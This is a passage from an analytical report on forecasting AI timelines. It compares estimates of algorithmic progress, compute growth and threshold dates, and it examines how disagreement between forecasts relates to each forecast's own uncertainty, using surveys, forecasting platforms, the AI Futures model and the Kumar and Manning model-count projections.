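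Quantiles avoid this problem. Faster growth always means a shorter wait, so for a fixed D the median wait is exactly D divided by the median growth rate, and the 95th percentile of the wait is exactly D divided by the 5th percentile of the growth rate. A forecaster can report the median, a few other percentiles and the chance that AI will not have reached the threshold by some year, even if that chance includes the possibility that AI never reaches it.

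### Measuring progress against a fixed level of performance

Algorithmic progress is much harder to measure than compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated it from how well about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They added time trends to Hoffmann's formula for loss, so that a given number of parameters or tokens counts for more each year. In their preferred version of the formula, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is 2.7-fold progress a year (range 1.8 to 6.3), which other papers usually round to threefold.

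They compared around 90 specifications. Pooling the ten that predicted best gave a similar median of 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, or from 1.6-fold to about 256-fold a year. The choice of specification therefore hardly changed the central estimate but greatly changed the upper limit on the yearly rate. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists a later calculation with updated data, which gives 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

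Compute and algorithms improved over the same years, so the data contain few cases where one changed without the other. When Ho and colleagues removed all transformers (the design behind most current language models), they estimated a doubling time for effective compute of 8.8 months, with an interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. That interval makes little sense because it includes both negative doubling times, which mean decline, and very small positive ones, which mean almost infinitely fast growth. Doubling times are reciprocals of growth rates, so they have the same problem as threshold dates.

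The method also assumes that all companies have equally good algorithms at any given time. Epoch AI calls this clearly false and reports a criticism that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an earlier study of image classifiers, found a similar doubling time of 8.95 months, with an interval of 3.55 to 25.40. But it used much the same approach and shares authors with the language study, so it only weakly confirms that study's result.

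### A common scale for benchmarks

Most tests of AI become too easy within a few years, which makes long-run progress hard to follow. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale using 1,324 scores. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on its capability C and the benchmark's difficulty d:

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-d_b)}}$$

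Here $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores on benchmark b rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still be compared through other models tested on both. Only differences on this scale have meaning, so the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty is set to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4's capability is then 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. The best models gained 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

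To separate algorithms from compute, they assume

$$C=k\ln F+b$$

where F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The average was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, each year.

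The estimates differ widely between the three families: fivefold for LLaMA (95% interval 2 to 10), fourfold for LLaMA 2 (1 to 10) and twentyfold for LLaMA 3.1 (7 to 50). The study's overall range of 1 to 50 runs from the lowest of these limits to the highest. Applying the law of total variance to the logarithms of the three estimates puts about two thirds of the variance between families. If three teams had each analysed one family, the same numbers would have appeared as a disagreement between studies. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

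Two estimates in their appendix differ more sharply. Estimating k from all models together gave 2.7-fold progress at the capability frontier, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. A regression of capability on compute and release date gave 20-fold, with an interval of 7 to 40. The intervals don't overlap, even though the same team used the same capability scale for both. The first method probably understates progress because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so it attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. For the same reason, the regression has trouble separating the effects of compute and algorithms.

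### Reaching a new level or catching up with an old one

The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The median line implied a 16-fold fall in compute each year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. Individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

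A critic in the comments suspected that two models known for using a lot of compute had inflated the result. Removing them left the median at 16-fold and lowered the weighted average to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew that claim. Other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer models may have had more preparation for the benchmarks, and the training figures leave out the extra compute that reasoning models use when they answer.

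The two nevertheless made similar forecasts. Each estimated the least training compute anyone would have used to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp by September 2026, a year after that model's release. The model itself was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher's central estimate was 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the critic's was 3 × 10²³, a difference of 0.2 OOM, while their 80% intervals were 2 and 1.2 OOM wide, respectively. On a logarithmic scale, their disagreement accounted for only about 2% of the total variance.

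Scher measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Forecasting when AI will first reach a threshold requires a different rate, that of algorithmic progress at the frontier. Catch-up could be faster because later developers can train on the outputs of earlier models and already know that the goal is achievable. A catch-up rate can be used to estimate how long it will be before a capability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes only 10²⁴. This is 4.2 years at threefold progress a year, 1.7 at 16-fold and 1.1 at 60-fold, regardless of how fast the largest training runs grow.

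A central concern of *The Closing Window* (2026) is that developers may eventually train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters. Its range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year combines two kinds of estimate.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) gives another estimate of frontier progress, 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. The paper estimates how much a model's time horizon rises with training compute and attributes the rest of the growth in METR's time horizons to algorithms.

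| Study | Central estimate, per year | Study's own range | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%, updated data) | Compute for a fixed loss, before any later fine-tuning |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6× | 1–50× (three model families) | Progress at the capability frontier |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× (95%) | Progress in frontier time horizons |
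| Scher | 16× or 60×, overall 20× | 2–200× (80%) | Catch-up to existing capabilities |

Similar numbers can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give figures of threefold or fourfold progress a year, but one is about training compute and another is about the price of running models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates into a baseline, including one from image classification and one from the cost of running models. Low between-study variance among such estimates could be a coincidence.

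### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates in the table treat algorithmic progress as a rate that can be added to the growth of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without particular innovations. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than half. Together, the innovations gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the main design before the transformer, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate gains.

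The change from LSTMs to transformers was different because its benefit grew with scale. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM at a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less at a harder one. Extending these curves to 2023 compute levels and adding estimates for other innovations gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The move to transformers and the better balance between model size and data that followed Hoffmann's study together contributed 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale.

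Gains that do not depend on scale account for the remaining factor of about 2.6, or only 9% a year. The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference model. Progress can look exponential when measured against an LSTM, whose disadvantage grows with compute, and be zero when measured against an early transformer.

This result depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the conclusions extend to about 10²³. It also notes that the study did not test better training data experimentally. Better data may account for much of the measured progress. Epoch AI's own best guess for all software progress, including later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

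*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds a smaller role for algorithms. Over the period it covers, compute at the frontier grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. At the same ratio on a log scale, fivefold annual growth in compute would accompany about 1.5-fold annual algorithmic progress. Some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, so no single rate describes the whole industry.

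### A threshold six orders of magnitude away

The threshold of six orders of magnitude (OOM) in this example is invented and is not an estimate of what any real capability requires. If training compute grows fivefold a year, central rates of algorithmic progress of 3, 6, 16 and 60 times a year mean the threshold is crossed in 5.1, 4.1, 3.2 and 2.4 years, respectively. The table compares this spread with other sources of uncertainty.

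| What varies | Range | Wait (years) | Width (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates of algorithmic progress | 60× to 3× | 2.4–5.1 | 2.7 |
| Range within Ho and colleagues (2025) | 50× to 1× | 2.5–8.6 | 6.1 |
| Distance, with 6× algorithmic progress | 4 to 8 OOM | 2.7–5.4 | 2.7 |
| Growth of training compute, with 6× algorithmic progress | 6× to 4× | 3.9–4.3 | 0.5 |

The range within one study is more than twice as wide as the spread of central estimates across studies. A reader who used that spread to measure uncertainty would miss most of the late dates.

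Those late dates depend heavily on the lower limit. Epoch AI's review lists the 2025 study's range as 2 to 50 instead of 1 to 50. A lower limit of 2 would shorten the longest wait from 8.6 years to 6.0, a change almost as large as the spread between central estimates. The two limits may differ partly because of rounding, so the 8.6 years is a rough figure.

Treating the range of 1 to 50 as a 95% interval gives g a standard deviation of 0.43. The variance formula then gives a wait of about 1.7 to 6.4 years, both ends of which are too short.

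Comparing variances is fairer than comparing a range of central estimates with a 95% interval. If we weight the four studies in the earlier table equally, use Scher's overall estimate, and treat each range as normal on a logarithmic scale, about 28% of the variance in the growth rate is between studies. Without Scher, it is about 10%. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from including Scher's catch-up rate in a calculation about the frontier. The central estimates of the other three studies give waits of 4.1 to 5.1 years.

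That agreement is also limited, because the 1.5-fold rate implied by *Secret Sauce* would give a wait of 6.9 years, longer than any of those estimates. The 2025 studies by Ho and by Whitfill could also share an error, since both use LLaMA 3.1 to estimate the effect of compute and rely on Epoch's compute figures.

Varying the compute distance to the threshold by two orders of magnitude either way affects the date about as much as going from the lowest central estimate of algorithmic progress to the highest. Settling the dispute over algorithmic progress would therefore still leave a wide range of dates if nobody knew how much compute the threshold required.

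Forecasters can avoid some of this uncertainty by stating the threshold as a capability. Suppose it is 2.3 units above today's best model on the Rosetta Stone scale. That distance is about six OOM of effective compute with k at its average of 0.168, 5.0 OOM with LLaMA 2's k of 0.20, and 8.3 OOM with LLaMA 3.1's k of 0.12. The implied growth of effective compute changes in the same proportion, so the errors in D and g cancel. If capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the wait is 4.2 years in all three cases. If D were fixed at six OOM, the same values of k would give waits from 3.0 to 5.0 years.

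The remaining uncertainty is in the capability trend. Its interval of 0.45 to 0.67 units a year gives a wait of 3.4 to 5.1 years. This estimate holds only while compute keeps growing and algorithms keep improving at their past rates. If compute slows, the forecast also depends on how much of the past progress came from each, which brings back the uncertainty in k.

### How the errors grow with distance

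If the growth rate is off by a constant amount, the date shifts in proportion to the distance to the threshold. An error of a given size in the distance itself shifts the date by the same number of years, however far away the threshold is.

| Distance | Central estimates, 60× to 3× | Range within one study, 50× to 1× | Distance wrong by 2 OOM either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOM | 0.8–1.7 years | 0.8–2.9 years | 0–2.7 years |
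| 6 OOM | 2.4–5.1 years | 2.5–8.6 years | 2.7–5.4 years |
| 12 OOM | 4.8–10.2 years | 5.0–17.2 years | 6.8–9.5 years |

For a near threshold, the forecast date depends more on how the threshold is defined than on the growth rate of compute. If the threshold is estimated to be two orders of magnitude (OOM) away, an error of two OOM could mean that AI has already reached it. If it is 12 OOM away, the range of growth rates within one study produces a range of dates more than four times as wide as the same error in distance would. In practice, the error in distance may also be larger for a far-off threshold, since forecasters know less about what the capability would require.

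The range within the study is about 2.3 times as wide as the spread between studies, however far away the threshold is. Both come from errors in the growth rate, so they widen in the same proportion as the threshold gets further away.

The error from chance year-to-year variation grows more slowly, with the square root of time if each year's variation is independent. If annual growth varies by 0.3 OOM around its average, this error would move the date by about 0.4 years at six OOM and 0.6 years at 12. Lasting changes in the growth rate, like those in the rival time-horizon curves, move the date much more.

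### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues examined one such change, in which companies can no longer increase compute as fast as before. Their model has two equations. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, the product of training compute C and an algorithmic multiplier A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

$$Y=F(AC),\qquad \frac{dA}{dt}\propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

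The constant β sets how much harder ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. Eventually, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, the growth rates of both terms in effective compute are proportional to the growth rate of total research compute.

From 2019 to 2025, time horizons and research compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In the model, this means that a given percentage increase in effective compute always raises the time horizon by a fixed percentage. The two growth rates are therefore proportional, so if compute's growth rate halves, the time horizon's does too.

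They checked part of this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. On logarithmic scales, a single slope relating training compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation within the groups they compared. This rose to 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently each model used its compute. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. They call this evidence limited because it covers only two families.

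The forecast uses press reports of OpenAI's past spending and of the company's projections to 2030. On this path, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years, because that threshold takes longer to reach and more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period. Allowing for the flattening at larger scales increases the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% from two years to seven.

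The delays are more useful than the dates, because the baseline assumes that time horizons double every seven months. METR's later measurements suggest faster growth. At that pace, AI could reach a one-month time horizon before compute growth slows in 2028, in which case the slowdown would cause little or no delay.

The most debatable assumption is that experiments limit algorithmic progress and researchers do not. This rules out a case in which AI systems do so much research that algorithms improve rapidly without more compute. If the model also includes human researchers, halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%, instead of 50%. But that calculation assumes that the number of researchers keeps growing at its recent rate and that AI does not replace them. The historical data cannot show whether experiments are the only limit, because anything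 that grew steadily from 2019 to 2025 would fit the time horizons about as well as compute does.

Gundlach's result makes a strong link to compute more plausible, because gains that depend on scale need larger training runs. Taken literally, the 2.6-fold gain that did not depend on scale implies that six orders of magnitude would take about 160 years if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a reason to doubt such extreme delays. Developers may have chosen algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were limited for a long time, they might find algorithms that make better use of small training runs.

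Slower growth in training compute would delay every study's date, because all of them add algorithmic progress to the same compute growth. The table shows how long it would take to reach the invented threshold if compute growth halves after two years and algorithmic progress either continues at the old rate or also halves, as in Whitfill's model.

| Algorithmic progress | No slowdown | Only compute slows | Both slow |
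|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.1 years | 6.4 years | 8.2 years |
| 6× | 4.1 years | 4.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 16× | 3.2 years | 3.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 60× | 2.4 years | 2.5 years | 2.8 years |

A slowdown in compute growth most delays the threshold dates from studies with the slowest algorithmic progress, because they have the most distance left when it starts. If the rates of compute growth and algorithmic progress both halve, the spread between the studies doubles from 2.7 years to 5.4. But a slowdown would be an error shared by all the studies, so the original spread doesn't reflect the risk of one. To include that risk, a forecaster has to put a distribution on future compute growth and apply the same draw from it to every study. Separate draws would treat the slowdowns as independent, so they would partly cancel in the average.

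## How published threshold dates differ, and how wide each forecast is

Published dates for human-level AI range over many decades. But when forecasts of roughly the same event are made at about the same time, their medians usually differ by much less than the width of each forecast's range. Some of the largest gaps between medians come from comparing forecasts of different events.

### How the main forecasts work

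Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report is the best-known forecast based on compute. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated the compute this would take from several biological anchors, such as the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime, or all the computation in the evolution of the human brain. She weighted these anchors to get a distribution for the compute required, then projected when better algorithms, cheaper hardware and larger budgets would meet that requirement.

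Cotra's anchors range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁵² FLOP, a span of 28 orders of magnitude (OOM). At the previous section's growth rate of 1.48 OOM a year, compute would take 19 years to grow that much. Much of the width of her forecast therefore comes from disagreement between anchors, which counts as within-study uncertainty only because she weighted them herself instead of publishing a separate forecast for each.

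In 2023, Epoch AI compared biological anchors with nine other forecasts. One of these, Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors, largely ignores how AI works and treats each year of research as a trial that has so far failed. The simplest rule of this kind is Laplace's, which gives a chance of success within the next m years, after n failures, of

$$\frac{m}{n+1+m}$$

Laplace's rule gives about a 29% chance of AGI by 2050, counting from the founding of the field in 1956. But the rule also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of success in their first year. Davidson used much lower starting probabilities, also considered trials based on compute and researchers' time, and forecast 11% by 2050.

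The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecasts the date of a narrower event, the arrival of an automated coder that can do all the coding work at a leading AI company. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extends METR's time horizons to a level the forecasters think such a system would need. The model allows for slower growth in compute and for AI speeding up AI research. Two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, choose their own settings and then adjust the result by judgment.

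The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Those for 2020 to 2023 come from a review by Epoch AI, which filled in some missing values by fitting curves.

| Forecast | Target | Method | Median | 80% range | Known overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Biological anchors | 2052 | 2031 to after 2100 | Source of Cotra's 2022 forecast |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, lower bar | Same model, updated | 2040 | 2026–2077 | Cotra's 2020 model |
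| Holden Karnofsky, 2021 | Transformative AI | Judgment | 2060 | 2024–2241 | Draws on several published models |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines better than humans at every task | 738 AI researchers | 2059 | 2029–2148 | – |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | General AI, by the platform's rules | 314 online forecasters | 2039 | 2025–2193 | – |
| Samotsvety, after September 2022 | Passing a demanding Turing test | Eight skilled forecasters | 2043 | 2024–2104 | Team chosen partly for results on Metaculus |
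| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | AI Futures Model and judgment | mid-2032 | mid-2027 to 2085 | METR data, same model as Kokotajlo |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | AI Futures Model and judgment | 2030 | – | METR data, same model as Lifland |

### Similar targets, wide ranges

At about the same time, the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus and Samotsvety each forecast when roughly human-level general AI would arrive. Their medians run from 2039 to 2059, a gap of 20 years, while their 80% ranges are 119, 168 and 80 years wide, respectively. The typical range is therefore about six times as wide as that gap.

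The law of total variance works better on the logarithm of the waiting time because these ranges have long right tails. If we count from the start of 2023 and treat each forecast as normal on that scale, differences between the forecasts account for only about 5% of the total variance. In calendar years, the share is about 3%.

The result is similar for transformative AI. Cotra's 2022 median is 20 years earlier than Karnofsky's, but their ranges are 51 and 217 years wide, and the difference between their forecasts again accounts for about 5% of the variance. Karnofsky's range may be unreliable, because Epoch AI derived it from a curve through only two of his probabilities, for 2060 and 2100. The curve gives a 24% chance by 2030, whereas Karnofsky had said only that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%.

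The two forecasters' medians for the automated coder are about two and a half years apart, while Lifland's range is more than 57 years wide. Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of very rapid progress by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI would not have arrived by 2050. If we use those figures as rough limits for the automated coder, the difference between the two forecasters accounts for about 3% of the variance.

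The split changes a great deal when the forecasts have different targets. The 2022 AI Impacts survey also asked about the full automation of labour, for which Sarma and colleagues give a median of 2164. Adding this to the three forecasts of human-level AI would widen the span of medians from 20 to 125 years, slightly more than the width of the typical range. If the added forecast were about as uncertain as the others, the between-forecast share of the variance would rise from 5% to about 23%, without adding any information about how fast AI is improving.

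### Where the methods really disagree

Some forecasters disagree substantially about similar targets. In Epoch AI's review, the probability of transformative or general AI by 2050 was 47% in Cotra's original model and 11% in Davidson's. Another model, which extrapolated from past changes in how economies produce goods, gave 8%. Probabilities for a fixed year are easier to compare here than medians, since several of the medians were after 2100.

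These models differ mainly in the evidence they use. Cotra assumed that enough compute would produce transformative AI, while the other two relied more on how rarely such large changes happen. More precise data on compute growth would narrow Cotra's range but would do little to settle whether compute is enough.

Epoch AI combined five models, weighting each by how much its staff trusted it. Biological anchors received half the weight on average, but the first three respondents gave it 0.76, 0.42 and 0.83. Their weights imply probabilities of about 38%, 26% and 41% that the threshold is reached by 2050, while equal weights would give 20%. The team's combined forecast had a median of 2089 and an 80% range from 2032 to 3022. None of the five models had a median between 2065 and 2100, so 2089 mostly reflects how the staff divided the weight between the earlier and later models.

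For the forecasts based on judgment, the team took the geometric mean of the odds instead of averaging the probabilities. The choice mattered less there because those forecasts were closer together. Applying either method to the published probabilities for 2050 gives 57%.

### Different events under the same name

A forecaster who changes the definition of the target can appear to have changed their mind about progress. Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years, partly because, according to Epoch AI, she came to think a less capable system would qualify.

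Forecasting platforms need rules for deciding when an event has happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that rules specific enough to check tend to describe an easier target than the broad definitions in surveys. This could explain part of the gap between Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey in the table.

People may also be giving dates for different stages of the same technology, like the researcher and the economist in the first section. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when widely adopted products use it, and when it measurably affects society. These stages can be far apart. Electrification raised productivity across US manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. AI may spread much faster, since companies can distribute software almost immediately.

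Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about this. Its documentation implied that the forecasts included possible slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed none. The project now forecasts what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible.

Allowing for a possible slowdown in development can move a forecast from above 50% to below it. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, gives a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 if nobody slows development down. Someone who agreed with him, but saw a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule out that date, would give 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

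### What a survey's average contains

Each respondent to a survey of AI researchers in effect gives a separate forecast, so the same questions arise on a larger scale. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 responded. Some gave the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years.

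Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve with a long right tail, to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves.

The averaged curve combines each respondent's own uncertainty with the disagreement between respondents. Its probability that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers reached 10% after 9 years and 50% after 45 years. Those two figures can't show how much of the spread comes from disagreement, but the regional results suggest that the disagreement was considerable. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave the same event a 50% chance within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

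The paper also gives a 95% bootstrap interval around the averaged curve, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast range. Grace and colleagues drew new samples from the original respondents 10,000 times and recalculated the average each time. The interval shows how much the average might have changed if they had surveyed a different sample of similar researchers.

Suppose 100 respondents all give a 50% chance that AI will reach some threshold by 2060. Every bootstrap sample would have the same average, so the bootstrap interval at 2060 would have no width, even though every respondent was completely unsure. If 50 respondents were certain that AI would reach the threshold by then and 50 were certain that it wouldn't, the average would still be 50%, but the interval would be about ±10 percentage points. With 10,000 respondents divided the same way, the interval would shrink to about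 ±1 point, although they would disagree just as much. The bootstrap interval therefore doesn't measure the respondents' uncertainty or the size of their disagreement.

The survey also contains a disagreement that its definitions can't explain. Some respondents were asked when "all occupations are fully automatable", and their averaged forecast reached 50% only after 122 years. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, so this date should be no later than the first. Deployment delays, the usual explanation, can't account for the gap, because respondents were asked only when such machines "could be built".

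Later AI Impacts surveys asked about similar targets. The table converts the 2016 answers to calendar years.

| Survey year | Better at every task | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for AI being able to do every task hardly moved, while the median for full automation moved 26 years later. It is hard to think of news about AI that would delay only the second date. More likely, answers about full automation are unstable because they depend heavily on who responds and how they read the question. Both medians had moved earlier by 2023, which looks more like a response to events. But because answers about full automation are unstable, it is hard to know how much of the 48-year change in that median was a response to events.

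### Two forecasters and one model

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts are close partly because they use the same model and data. Changing one assumption can move the date by more than the gap between the two forecasts. With Kokotajlo's settings, the December 2025 model gave a median of 2029 for the automated coder. Replacing its faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth moved the median to 2034, or to 2030 with the recent doubling time of about four months.

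The group's earlier model, published in April 2025 alongside a scenario called *AI 2027*, gave much earlier dates than the December version. With Lifland's median settings, the April model dated a superhuman coder, a milestone somewhat more demanding than an automated coder, to January 2027 or September 2028, depending on the growth curve. The December model gave December 2031. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the modelling changes moved the group's views more than new evidence did. The largest change added about two years to the forecast by reducing the effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated. Part of that reduction came from correcting a bug.

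Three months later, the medians moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. METR's newer measurements had led both to assume faster growth. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With a doubling time of four months, that change brings the date forward by about six months, even if AI improves no faster.

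The project's next update tried to rely less on time horizons. It added a forecast based on AI companies' revenue and one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now $u_0$, an automated coder corresponds to $u^*$, and the doubling time is d, the wait is

$$T=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

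Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months. The wait depends heavily on the current uplift in programmers' speed. It would be 13 months if uplift were already 4, the average in an internal survey at Anthropic, and 44 months if it were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

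All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the methods share a model of compute growth and automation, and the same people guessed the inputs. The AI Futures Project says its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of a simplified uplift model before choosing his settings.

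Other forecasts may not add much independent evidence either. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) mentions a timelines model by one of its researchers, but that model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi reports that METR estimated Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. In a later update, all the AI Futures forecasters expected an AI that could fully automate AI research to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's previous median for that milestone was around 2030. METR's report was the biggest single influence on the new forecasts, so an error in its estimate would have moved all of them in the same direction.

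### A test on past compute thresholds

Forecasts about compute thresholds are easier to check because databases record which models have passed them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models would exceed thresholds used in regulation. They projected the total compute available for AI, estimated the share that would go to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes based on past patterns. They ran this simulation 1,000 times, varying the most uncertain quantities, such as the largest model's share of training compute.

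Their median forecast was 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Their simulations also show when a higher threshold might be crossed, giving at most a 5% chance of a model above 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2025 and at least a 95% chance by the end of 2027. This 90% interval of about two years is far narrower than any of the ranges for human-level AI. Forecasting when a model will cross a compute threshold doesn't require estimating how much compute a capability needs, and that estimate was the source of Cotra's 28 orders of magnitude.

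Kumar and Manning tested the method by simulating 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the actual counts. All 24 actual counts, 12 for fixed thresholds and 12 for thresholds set relative to the largest model, were inside the 90% intervals. These are the results for fixed thresholds, with the actual count followed by the median and interval.

| Threshold | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
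| 10²³ FLOP | 2; 1 (0–4) | 9; 13 (8–27) | 29; 29 (19–60) | 54; 54 (36–128) |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 3; 2 (0–3) | 8; 8 (3–10) | 19; 22 (13–44) |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 0; 0 (0–0) | 4; 4 (0–5) |

Kumar and Manning call this "considerable evidence" that their future intervals will also contain the actual counts. That seems too strong, mainly because a model should do well on the data used to build it. They fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all four test years, and chose the range for the largest model's share by looking at past shares.

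The 24 results are also far from independent. Four are zeros that the forecasting model predicted with no uncertainty. Every AI model above 10²⁴ FLOP is also above 10²³, and a year with unusually large training runs affects every count for that year. If the test amounts to four independent years, intervals that contain the true count only half the time would still pass once in 16 attempts.

If anything, the retrodicted intervals look too wide. The actual count equalled the median in four of the eight table cells where the model allowed any uncertainty. Like PITs that bunch around 0.5, this suggests that the model included more uncertainty than the data required. But these data were used to build the model, so the close fit is weak evidence of how well it would predict new data.

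The end of 2024 was a slightly better test, because Kumar and Manning had not fitted the model to that year's data. They estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval of 18 to 27, and Epoch AI had counted 24. But their simulation used the actual size of the year's largest model, which a forecaster wouldn't have known in advance.

The forecast to 2028 also has uncertainties that the test couldn't reveal. Kumar and Manning found two estimates of how fast compute for AI grows, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year, and gave the first three times the weight of the second, for a central rate of about 4.1-fold. They then added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the simulations seldom came near the higher estimate. The interval therefore leaves out most of the disagreement between the two estimates. They also say that their intervals do not account for the models missing from their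 database, which includes only notable ones.

### What later evidence says about the ranges

A few much older forecasts of human-level AI have reached their dates. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it for 2010, based on the computing power of the brain, and in 1999 he revised this to 2040. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post considers the track record of such forecasts surprisingly good, partly because Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted the late 2020s in about 2000. Their forecasts may prove accurate, but Moravec's first date was clearly wrong. None of these forecasts gave a range, so they can't show whether ranges were too narrow.

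A later compute-based model by Davidson originally dated AGI to 2040. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected, and with newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that updated data put the central estimates of compute-based models around 2030. That is earlier than 2031, the 10th percentile of Cotra's 2020 forecast. If the newer estimates are about right, her range was too narrow on the early side, even though it extended beyond 2100.

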